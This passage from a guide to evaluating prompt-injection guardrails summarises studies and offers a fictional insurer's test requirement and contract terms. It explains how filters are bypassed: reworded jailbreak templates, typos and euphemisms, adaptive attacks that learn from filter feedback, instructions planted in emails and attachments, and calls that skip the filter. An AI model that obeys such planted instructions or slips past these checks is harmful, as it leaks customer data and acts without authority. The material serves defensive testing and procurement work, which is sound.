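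The set-up can also change a ranking. Young ran five of the guardrails with seven instruction templates, the fixed text that tells the model how to classify a prompt. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy on the full set ranged from 49% to 69%, enough to move it from fourth place to level with the weakest of the nine. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point. Two other guardrails answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% and 14% of their responses. A buyer who sets up a guardrail differently from its testers may therefore get a different result.

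Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B does best by that criterion, losing 6.5 points, but it correctly classified only half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the harmless ones. A filter that guessed at random would score about 50% on both public and new prompts and so have no gap. A small gap indicates a good guardrail only if the guardrail also has a high detection rate on new attacks and a low false positive rate.

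### Rewording a known attack

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provide more direct evidence of familiarity because they changed the wording of an attack while keeping its logic. Their paper, *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, was presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP. They tested 15 set-ups, of which 13 were guardrails and two used a general-purpose model with different instructions, on 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones.

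In one experiment, the researchers placed each request inside a published jailbreak template that comes in five variants, then rewrote the template and repeated the test. The table shows results for four of the guardrails. In the two template columns for unsafe requests, the attacker uses whichever variant works best for each request.

| Guardrail | Unsafe requests missed, no template | Missed, published template | Missed, reworded template | Harmless requests flagged, published template |
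|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 29% | 92–100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 15% | 68% | 0–45% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 33% | 80% | 0% |

Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe request in the published template, so a replay test with that template would have given it a perfect score. But it also flagged every harmless request, so it was evidently reacting to the template rather than the request inside. When the researchers changed the template's wording, the guardrail missed nearly all the unsafe requests.

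The evidence is weaker for the other guardrails. ShieldGemma 9B let all the harmless requests through, so it showed no sign of having learned to block the template itself. The new wording may also simply be a better attack, since it raised the original Llama Guard's miss rate from 80% to 100% even though that model had shown little resistance to the published version. Bassani and Sanchez conclude only that Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have trained on this attack or similar ones.

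The pattern was similar for 84 other jailbreak templates that people had shared online. MD-Judge, a guardrail from academic researchers, caught every unsafe request in every template, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests. Some of these templates are arguably objectionable whatever they contain, so not all of those flags are clear mistakes. Even so, its perfect detection rate is poor evidence that it can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

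Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 10% of the prompts made by placing 100 unsafe requests in these 84 templates, but every request got past it in at least one template. The attack success rate against the filter was therefore about 10% per attempt and 100% per request, using only existing templates.

Small changes to the request itself also affected the results. When the researchers introduced one typing error into each keyword, choosing the most effective kind of error for each request, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 20% of the unsafe requests, up from 1%. When they replaced blunt language with euphemisms, it missed 32%. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe request with typing errors, but it also flagged between 40% and 62% of harmless requests with the same errors, which would be a serious problem for a company whose customers often make typing errors.

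Bassani and Sanchez warn against concluding much from the good results on their test. It uses 100 very explicit requests, so it can reveal a weakness in a guardrail but can't show that the guardrail would also catch subtler requests.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can do well on public prompts without memorising any of them. Many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. Suppose all the harmless emails in the training data come from one company's archive and all the attacks from a jailbreak forum. The classifier can then get nearly every answer right by learning to tell the archive's text from the forum's. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

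One way to look for shortcuts is to test a very crude classifier. Zizzo and colleagues trained one that looks only at which words and punctuation marks a prompt contains, not their order. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier reached 0.99 on held-back prompts from the collections it had trained on. This could mean that attacks in general are easy to recognise from their vocabulary, or only that the attacks in these collections are.

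The usual test of a classifier cannot distinguish between those explanations. Researchers combine all their datasets, hold back some prompts at random, train the classifier on the rest and test it on the prompts they held back. The test prompts are new, but every dataset appears on both sides of the split, so a classifier that has learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from will still do well.

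Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage:

1. Set one whole dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset it has never seen.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, then combine the results.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. This means a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack 0.4% of the time in the usual test and 8.8% of the time in the stricter one. Across this model and three others, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

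The results behind the combined figure differ widely between datasets. On a set of emails from Enron, the defunct energy company, the probe wrongly flagged less than 1% of messages when its training data included other Enron emails, and about 17% when it included none. On one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on another it fell by about one percentage point.

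Results for the same dataset also depended on the underlying model. InjecAgent is a benchmark that plants instructions in the results an agent's tools return. When InjecAgent was left out of the training data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B still detected 98.9% of the benchmark's attacks, but the probe on a smaller Qwen model detected none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in the usual test.

Fomin tested whether shortcuts were available by training another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using a processed version of the activations and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. The main probe also used the raw activations, so it had access to the information needed for a shortcut.

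Establishing whether the probe used it is harder. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, Fomin removed the parts of the activations that best identified the datasets. This slightly reduced accuracy on unseen datasets, which suggests that they also help to detect attacks. None of the seven remedies in the study came close to removing the gap.

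Some of this also has a simpler explanation. A dataset left out of training differs in its attacks as well as its formatting, so the test measures the effect of both at once. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, because real traffic will also differ from the training data in both respects. In either case, the usual test overstates how well the classifier will do.

Detection rates on unfamiliar collections fall much less for some classifiers than for others. Zizzo and colleagues kept nine collections out of training. On these, the word-based classifier's detection rate fell from 62% to 40%, while that of DeBERTa, a small neural network, fell only from 96% to 91%. However, the published results imply that DeBERTa's false positive rate rose about sevenfold, from about 0.4% to about 2.9%.

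A buyer cannot run leave-one-dataset-out testing on a finished product, because each round requires retraining the classifier. The supplier can run it and share the results, but as Fomin points out, this testing does not measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when so many products score close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, was saturated for the leading guardrails that Harsh and colleagues tested. The top five caught between 99% and 100% of the 103 HarmBench prompts in the study. On StrongREJECT, a similar set, four of the five caught everything, but Qwen Guard, the top-ranked filter overall, caught only 55%, a weakness that a buyer using only HarmBench would have missed.

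Benchmarks for AI agents have the same problem. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025, revised March 2026), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested two simple filters placed between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output without any suspicious instructions. It needs no special training, and the researchers gave it the same instructions for every benchmark.

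The table shows the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o, and a limitation of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, Sanitizer | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 58% | 0% | Some planted text overwrites information the agent needs |
| Agent Security Bench | 69% | 16% | The benchmark forces the attacker's tools on the agent |
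| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8% | 0.3% | No measure of whether the agent still does its job |
| τ-bench | 56% | 0% | No attacks of its own, so the researchers added some |

The researchers describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, although 16% of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded. They attribute these successes to tools that the benchmark counts as malicious even when they do something harmless. The Sanitizer still had the lowest attack success rate on that benchmark of the defences they compared.

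Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also ran the Sanitizer on two other models whose training data, like GPT-4o's, predates AgentDojo's release in June 2024, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. These models could not have memorised the benchmark, although they had probably seen similar attacks. The simplest explanation is that a capable language model can easily spot AgentDojo's standard attacks.

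Flaws in the benchmarks also distort scores. In Agent Security Bench, the agent is supposed to choose its own tools, but the benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. Most of the original attacks had therefore succeeded because the benchmark added the attacker's tools. A filter tested on the original version could appear to stop many attacks that would not have happened in a real system.

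InjecAgent's basic attacks succeed only 8% of the time against an undefended agent, which leaves little room to measure how much a filter helps. The benchmark also does not check whether the agent can still complete its tasks, so a prompt-injection detector can score very well on it while making the agent much less useful. On τ-bench, one detector of this kind stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 52% without the detector.

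AgentDojo does measure task completion, but sometimes incorrectly. In one task, the planted text replaces the details of a bill that the agent has to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. In another, the scoring requires exactly one new message in a colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right message plus an extra one fails. After the researchers corrected such problems, an undefended agent's task completion under attack rose from 61% to 72%. The uncorrected version would make an attack seem more disruptive than it was.

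The researchers then wrote stronger attacks to test the Sanitizer and PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model. PromptArmor's developers had reported that less than 1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The new test had three stages, and each stage after the first targeted only the cases where the previous attacks had failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack, and the second used seven new fixed templates. In the third, a language model with information about how the defence worked revised its attacks over ten rounds of feedback.

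| Filter | After the existing attack | After the new templates | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 72% | 76% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 13% | 30% |

PromptArmor failed mostly against the new templates, before any adaptation began. A private static test with similar attacks would have exposed the weakness. The Sanitizer held up better against the templates, and more than half of the successful attacks on it came from the adaptive stage. Its perfect score on AgentDojo was therefore misleading in the same way as the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned for other defences.

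These figures come from one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, a simulated office chat service. The team that built the Sanitizer also designed the attacks, so the comparison with PromptArmor would be more convincing if it came from someone else. The attacker also had only ten rounds, and a more persistent one would probably have beaten the Sanitizer more than 30% of the time.

### Public guardrail benchmarks in 2026

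There is still no common standard for evaluating guardrails, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, carried out this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guardrails are among the products it covers, and states that it did the analysis independently. It includes several recent products, but all three of its datasets date from 2023 or 2024:

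- WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless prompts, some written by people and some generated by a model. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed one of the guardrails in the comparison.
- ToxicChat consists of real messages to a public chatbot. About 7% are toxic.
- XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words and 200 unsafe ones.

Together they supply 7,232 prompts, all public long enough for the newest guardrails to have been trained on them. A buyer cannot tell from the scores whether the developers did this.

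The comparison usefully reports detection of unsafe prompts and acceptance of safe ones separately, along with the delay each guardrail adds. XSTest helps find filters that react to single words, such as one that blocks a question about how to "kill" a computer process. But Artificial Analysis tested only single user prompts. It did not score the assistant's answers, and it lists conversations with several turns, tool calls, images and company-specific policies as topics for future benchmarks. A company that wants to protect an email agent from planted instructions would learn very little from the ranking.

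Bhagwatkar and colleagues have released corrected versions of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They advise against relying on scores from InjecAgent or the original Agent Security Bench, and recommend their revised AgentDojo with stronger, adaptive attacks.

Better public benchmarks will help, but they can lose their value once suppliers have the prompts, as the Spycar test did. Young withheld the full templates for the new prompts, and Bassani and Sanchez are holding back their test material until developers have dealt with the weaknesses. They did this to prevent misuse, but it also keeps the prompts out of training data. However, other researchers cannot check whether the withheld prompts were fair, which is a concern because some of Young's published examples are ambiguous. A buyer with a private test set faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the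 supplier may reasonably ask to see the attacks its product failed to stop.

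## Writing the requirement and the contract before testing

"Blocks prompt injection" is a common way to describe a guardrail, but no test result can contradict that description. When an attack gets through, the supplier can answer that the attack was unusual, that the tester had too much help, that the model should have refused, or that the buyer chose the wrong threshold. Any of these answers may be fair. A buyer who settles these points in writing before testing does not have to argue about them after a bad result, when the launch date is close.

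The UK government's AI Security Institute gives similar advice to developers of the most capable models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests rewriting a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, as a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It also suggests naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. This helps, but "prevent" is still too vague for a tester to fail a product on. The requirement also needs to specify an observable harm, the attacker's means, the parts under test, a limit on false alarms and a pass mark.

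A harm is observable if two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. They might disagree about whether an assistant "followed malicious instructions", but not about whether it sent a customer's bank details to an outside address. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends pairing each attack with such a check, for example a search for the sensitive data in the output, so testers can automate most of the counting. If the system can take actions, OWASP advises checking for the action itself, because that usually works better than scanning the model's answer.

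### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target. The last column applies them to a guardrail.

| Access | What the attacker can see | When an attacker might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | The filter's structure, learned weights and intermediate calculations | Anyone can download the filter |
| Scores | The filter's score for each text the attacker sends | The supplier's service returns scores to every customer |
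| Final answer only | A verdict or a reply, without a score | The attacker uses the finished system from outside |

The levels differ in how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. An attacker with full access to the filter's internals can calculate which changes to a text would lower its score. An attacker who sees only scores can tell whether a change brought a blocked text closer to the threshold. An attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell how close a blocked text came to passing.

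The right access level depends partly on how the supplier distributes the filter. An outsider who sends an email to the buyer's system sees a reply at most, but may be able to practise on a downloaded copy of the filter or through a supplier account. Buyers may miss this if they think only about access to their own system.

Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues do the same. A buyer should usually make this assumption too, because suppliers like to name their customers in public, and a requirement that depends on nobody finding out which filter a company uses could fail as soon as someone does.

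The budget is more open to debate. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it within a day, but they accept that a defence can be secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. That standard is sensible for research, but a buyer may reasonably accept a filter that costs more to beat than a fraudster could gain. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that has people attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort evasion takes, and uses the estimate to argue that the remaining risk is low.

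A buyer can state effort as a number of attempts, working days or money. Attempts are the easiest to count, but a hundred attempts by an expert are a stronger test than a hundred by a script, so the requirement should also specify the testers' skill and time.

The choice of testing tools comes after these decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help the testers check the building but could give them away if they are trying to talk their way past the staff. Similarly, a tool that types jailbreaks into a chat window simulates the wrong kind of attacker for a system that reads email.

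### Testing the filter alone or the whole system

The main reason to test the filter alone is that the supplier controls nothing else. A tester can cheaply send it thousands of texts and get a verdict on each, and the result still holds when the buyer changes the model behind the filter. Testing the filter alone also avoids crediting it with the model's refusals. In the tests on GPT-5 Mini, for example, the published attack template failed even with no filter in place.

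But the harm happens only if the whole system fails, so a test of the filter alone can exaggerate the danger. Texts disguised well enough to pass a filter are often too weak to work on the model, as Microsoft's email contest showed. Testing only the filter can also miss a danger completely if attachments or tool results reach the model without passing through it.

OWASP therefore recommends sending attacks by the same route as real traffic, with the filters, model versions, instructions, tools, permissions and settings used in production. For planted instructions, this may require a test interface that inserts the hostile text where untrusted documents normally enter. OWASP also recommends testing some components separately, such as by sending forbidden tool calls to the access control software without going through the model, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions offers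 no firm protection against injection.

A buyer needs the result for the filter alone to judge whether the supplier has delivered what it promised, and the result for the whole system to decide whether to switch that system on. A supplier can reasonably refuse to guarantee the whole-system result, because it depends on a model and permissions that the buyer chose.

### The requirement of an invented insurer

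The insurer in this example and its numbers are fictional. Its assistant reads 200,000 emails a day and may send replies and open claim files. The insurer wants a filter that scans every incoming email and attachment before the assistant reads it. Blocked emails go to a small team that checks them by hand. The insurer can tolerate 200 wrongly blocked emails a day, or one in a thousand.

Its written requirement reads as follows:

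1. Harm: No email from an outsider may cause the assistant to send a customer's personal data to anyone without a right to it, or to open a claim file that the policyholder has not authorised.
2. Attacker: The attacker can send emails and attachments from any ordinary address and sees only the assistant's replies. The attacker knows which filter the insurer uses and what the assistant can do, and can practise on a separate account with the supplier, seeing whatever the supplier shows its customers.
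3. Budget: Two experienced testers have ten working days. For each attack goal they may send up to 500 emails to the insurer's test system. Practice on the separate account does not count towards the 500.
4. System under test: The testers attack a full copy of the production system, with the same versions, settings, tools and permissions but with invented customers. They also test the filter alone, with the same settings.
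5. Exclusions: The test does not cover stolen mailboxes, forged sender addresses or ordinary false claims. Other controls deal with these.
6. False alarms: The filter wrongly blocks no more than 200 emails in a normal day's traffic of 200,000.
7. Pass mark for the filter: At the setting that meets item 6, the filter flags at least 90% of a private set of attacks that the supplier has never seen.
8. Pass mark for the whole system: At that same setting, the testers achieve none of 60 attack goals. They have achieved a goal if the harm occurs even once.
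9. Failure: If the whole system misses its pass mark, the assistant may draft replies and prepare claim files, but an employee must approve each one.

The exclusions matter because the harm in item 1 has causes other than prompt injection. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's email account can ask for a new claim file in ordinary language, and no prompt-injection filter should be expected to detect that. OWASP advises testers to report the threats they did not test, so that nobody assumes the system passed on those threats.

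The budget of 500 emails is based on evidence about adaptive attackers. Teams that beat the judge model in Microsoft's contest needed about 500 attempts on average. A limit of 20 would have missed at least half of the successful searches against the four guardrails that Nasr and colleagues placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The volume of 500 emails would not attract attention either, because it is only 0.25% of a day's traffic.

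The insurer applies the same strict pass mark to leaked customer data and wrongly opened claim files, though it could have set a more lenient one for the whole system. Under OWASP's rule, a test fails if the buyer cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. If the attack sets off an alert, the buyer may also consider how quickly staff would respond. A few wrongly opened claim files might be tolerable because staff can close them, but the insurer worries that an open file could lead to a payment. Nobody can recall a customer's data once it has been emailed outside the company.

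The insurer should expect to fail this test. The adaptive search achieved most of its goals against each of those four guardrails, although it had scores to guide it. Item 9 therefore sets out an agreed fallback. Without one, a manager under pressure to launch could turn a failure into a "conditional pass".

A chat assistant would also need a limit on the delay the guardrail adds, which Wang and colleagues calculate as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. An email can wait a few seconds, so the insurer sets no limit.

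### What official guidance and the law require

The insurer had to choose these numbers itself because the main official documents do not supply them. The most directly useful of these documents is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. Under this standard, the insurer is a "system operator" and the filter's supplier is a "developer". The standard requires system operators to test a system before deploying it, with support from developers, and recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills. It also requires system operators to assess the risks of any external component.

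ETSI does not specify how many attacks a test needs, whether the attacker must adapt or what result counts as a pass, so a company that replayed 50 famous jailbreaks before launch could argue that it had met the testing provision. European standards are also voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A buyer can make ETSI's standard binding by naming it in the supplier's contract, preferably with the relevant "should" provisions changed to "shall".

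The duties in the EU's AI Act that are closest to this subject apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their behaviour, with measures that cover, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err. Instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test, but leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., identifies legal and technical shortcomings in these provisions.

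The insurer's assistant is probably outside this category. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but the assistant answers email and opens claim files. That could change if the insurer later used it to help set health insurance premiums.

The duties do not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the insurance uses above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will be subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

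The same regulation lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as a safeguard under a different duty. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that can foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on both known misuse and reasonably foreseeable ways of getting around them. A provider would struggle to show adequacy with a replay test alone. The ban does not apply to the insurer's emails, but its wording is closer to a test criterion for guardrails than anything in Article 15.

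US guidance on this subject has mostly consisted of proposals and consultations, none of which obliges a buyer to run a particular test. NIST, the federal standards agency, published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It later asked for comments, due by February 2026, on an outline for predictive AI. Its AI centre, CAISI, asked for evidence on the security of agents in a Federal Register notice (2026), and the replies may inform later guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, gives an overview of those replies.

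The AI Security Institute's advice is voluntary too, and covers users' attempts to misuse a model, so a buyer worried about planted instructions has to adapt it. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers. After stating the requirement, a developer describes its safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends having third parties collect or review the evidence, but leaves the developer to decide how much is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that even in that field, where the possible harm is far greater than from a leaked insurance policy, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

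### Questions for the supplier

Before paying for a test, the insurer can learn a good deal by asking the supplier questions, starting with where the training data came from. ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained any public training data and where it came from, because someone may have tampered with it. The same record would show whether the filter was trained on the benchmarks in the sales brochure. ETSI only recommends passing such documentation on to customers, so the insurer has to ask for it.

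The question should cover more than training. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* points out that suppliers can truthfully deny training on a well-known benchmark and still make sure their product does well on it. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits when buyers distrust suppliers' figures, and it offers no evidence of how common this is. Even so, a supplier could do this by using a benchmark to choose between two versions of a filter or to set its threshold. The insurer should ask whether any published benchmark influenced such decisions, and whether the product contains a model that attackers can download.

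For every advertised detection rate, the supplier should give the threshold, the false positive rate at that threshold and the kind of harmless text used to measure it. A supplier may advertise 97% detection based on a setting that would block thousands of the insurer's harmless emails a day. The insurer also needs to know whether customers can choose that threshold and whether it is the default.

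The supplier should then describe any tests against adaptive attackers, including what the attackers could see, how many attempts they had, how skilled they were and how often they succeeded. A report of no bypasses means little without these details. A supplier that reports several successful attacks and explains what it changed afterwards may deserve more confidence than one that reports none. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with system operators.

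It also matters who paid the tester, who chose the attacks and whether the supplier could stop publication. Most serious testing costs money, and a paid test can be honest. But according to Mindgard, buyers without specialist knowledge often ask the supplier how to test the product and then run the test it suggests, which gives the supplier influence over the test. Mindgard also reports that adaptive attackers can bypass every guardrail it has seen. This claim helps Mindgard's business, but it is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found when they compared 12 defences.

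If the insurer hires its own testers, it has to judge them as well. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a voluntary guide to choosing firms and tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the warning signs include stock jailbreak collections presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that check what a model writes but not its tool calls. Good signs include new findings from custom tests, reproducible results, and manual checks of serious findings. The guide also recommends asking how long a testing firm keeps its clients' data and whether it passes any to other model providers. For an insurer whose emails contain medical details, the answers alone could rule out some firms.

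The last question is whether the supplier sells the filter as a security boundary or as a best-effort measure. A supplier selling a security boundary promises that attackers cannot cross it and treats each bypass as a defect to repair, while one selling a best-effort filter expects some attacks to get through. Advertising may suggest a boundary while the terms of service disclaim one, so the insurer should have the contract state which it is.

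A best-effort filter can still be worth buying, but then the insurer needs firm limits elsewhere. For example, it could add a rule in ordinary software that lets the assistant send personal data only to the email address on the customer's policy. This rule works no matter how persuasive the hostile email is. ETSI has a similar but more general requirement that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

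### Contract terms

The insurer needs permission to attack the product before testing begins, because buying a service does not automatically include it. Young left commercial services out of the comparison of ten guardrails because their terms of use restrict adversarial testing. The insurer's contract should name the test accounts, the dates, the volume of traffic and the outside firms that may take part, and should allow automated tools. It should also bar the supplier from suspending the accounts during the test. ETSI requires developers who offer a programming interface to outside customers to protect it from attack, for example by limiting how fast customers can send requests. A test will look very much like the activity that such limits are meant to stop.

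A test of the whole system also involves other companies' services, so the insurer needs permission from the supplier of the language model and perhaps from its own cloud and email providers. It should also get the right to keep the results and show them to auditors, regulators and advisers.

The supplier will probably want to see the attacks that succeeded, and it can't repair much without them. One compromise is for the insurer to wait until the verdict is final, then hand over a few examples from each attack family (a group of attacks that share one underlying idea). The insurer keeps the rest for later tests and stops using the disclosed ones as private attacks.

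An acceptance test applies only to the version that the testers attacked. Detection rates can differ greatly between versions, as they do between Meta's current and previous classifiers, and a later update could make a filter worse for a particular buyer. ETSI requires developers to notify system operators of security updates, but sets no notice period. It recommends that developers test major updates as if they were new models, but does not define "major". It also suggests preview access and separate version numbers so that customers can evaluate changes themselves.

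The insurer therefore writes its own terms. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the filter or its default threshold, and keeps the old version available during that time. In an emergency the supplier may update at once, but must tell the insurer the same day. The contract also lists the events that trigger a retest:

| Event | What the insurer tests again |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the filter or its threshold | Private attacks and ordinary emails; the adaptive test too if the supplier has retrained the filter |
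| The insurer changes the model or its instructions | The adaptive test of the whole system |
| The assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new source of text | An adaptive test of the new route |
| Someone reports a bypass and the supplier repairs it | New attacks from the same family, and ordinary emails |
| A year passes without a full test | Everything, with new attacks |

The insurer should pay for retests triggered by its own decisions, and the supplier should pay for those that follow the supplier's changes and repairs. The yearly test follows the AI Security Institute's advice to reassess safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can weaken a filter even if nobody has changed it.

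ETSI requires developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report weaknesses such as bypasses, but it does not set a deadline for repairs. The insurer asks the supplier to confirm a report within two working days and to deliver a repair within ten. Until the repair arrives, the insurer can have employees approve every reply. If the supplier can't repair the weakness, it must tell the insurer, as ETSI also requires for threats that developers cannot resolve.

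The contract also has to define what counts as a repair. The quickest response to a reported attack is to block its exact wording. The filter will then stop the same email if it is resent, but an attacker can easily evade the block by rephrasing. Blocking anything that looks remotely similar is also a mistake, because it stops customers' ordinary messages. The insurer accepts a repair only if the filter stops new attacks built on the same idea and still wrongly blocks no more than 200 emails a day.

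If the filter misses its own pass mark (item 7) or exceeds the limit on false alarms, the supplier gets one chance to repair it before a retest with new attacks. After a second failure, the insurer can end the contract without penalty and recover prepaid fees. If an update causes the failure, the insurer can also demand a return to the last version that passed. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, but gives the buyer no right to a refund.

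Suppliers can fairly object to terms that treat every bypass as a breach of contract. Given the evidence from adaptive tests, an honest supplier could not promise to prevent every bypass, and a buyer who insisted on that promise might end up with the least careful bidder. The insurer's contract avoids this by tying payment to the results of agreed tests. If someone discovers a bypass later, the supplier must repair the filter on time, and it breaches the contract only if it fails to do so.

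## Assembling the test material: known attacks, private attacks and ordinary traffic

After signing the contract, the insurer collects three separate sets of emails to test the filter. Known attacks show whether the filter covers every path to the assistant and whether an update has broken anything. Private attacks, which the supplier has never seen, show roughly how many unfamiliar attacks the filter catches. Ordinary emails show how often it blocks harmless ones. A single score for all three would hide these separate results, as the combined accuracy figures did in Young's study.

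### Known attacks: checking the installation

A few public attacks are enough for this job, because the tester varies the route and keeps the attack the same. Microsoft's email contest is a convenient source because the organisers published the submissions. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of first-phase emails achieved the contest's full goal. The data record how far each email got, so the insurer can pick from the ones that worked.

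Suppose text reaches the assistant through email bodies, PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets, scanned letters and calendar invitations, and customers write in English, French and German. One attack in each combination makes 18 emails. Each needs a harmless version in the same format and language, because otherwise a filter that blocks every spreadsheet would look like one that detects attacks in spreadsheets. Language can also cause false alarms. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support site, a developer complains that the filter blocked a French instruction as sexual content when it told a chatbot to ask users whether they preferred formal or informal address.

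For each of the 36 emails, the tester checks both the verdict and the filter's log. If an attack gets through and the log has an entry for it, the filter received the text but missed the attack. If there is no entry, the installation is at fault. Scanned letters need particular attention because a text filter can't read a picture until other software has extracted the words.

Long attachments need a separate test. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 freely available detectors as their documentation prescribes. Most cut off text beyond a fixed length, often 512 tokens (less than two pages). The insurer therefore also puts a known attack on the last page of a long document.

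Some traffic may never reach the filter. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) points out that a background task can call the model directly unless someone has denied it permission. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud platform can apply guardrails to every call an agent makes through a central gateway. A call that bypasses the gateway would also bypass those guardrails. The insurer lists every program with permission to use the model and tries to reach the model from each one without going through the filter, which should fail every time.

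The tester also has to break the filter on purpose. A system "fails open" if it lets text through when the filter is down, and "fails closed" if it holds the text back. Failing open can happen by accident. Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error, because a program that looks only for the verdict "blocked" will treat an error as a pass. The insurer writes down what it expects before causing each fault:

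| Fault | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| The filter does not answer within ten seconds | The email waits in a queue and the assistant does not read it |
| The filter returns an error | The same, and staff get an alert |
| The filter cannot open a password-protected attachment | The email goes to the checking team |
| The email is longer than the filter can handle | Software splits it and the filter scans every part |
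| The filter recovers after an hour | The filter scans the waiting emails before the assistant reads any |

An hour's outage would leave about 8,300 emails in the queue, so the last check is worth running at full volume. A system that handles three queued emails may time out with thousands and start letting them through.

After the first run, the insurer saves the verdict and score for every email and reruns the set whenever anything changes. It compares the results email by email, because an update that fixes two misses and introduces two others leaves the total unchanged, even though the new misses may both be in German PDFs.

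### Writing private attacks

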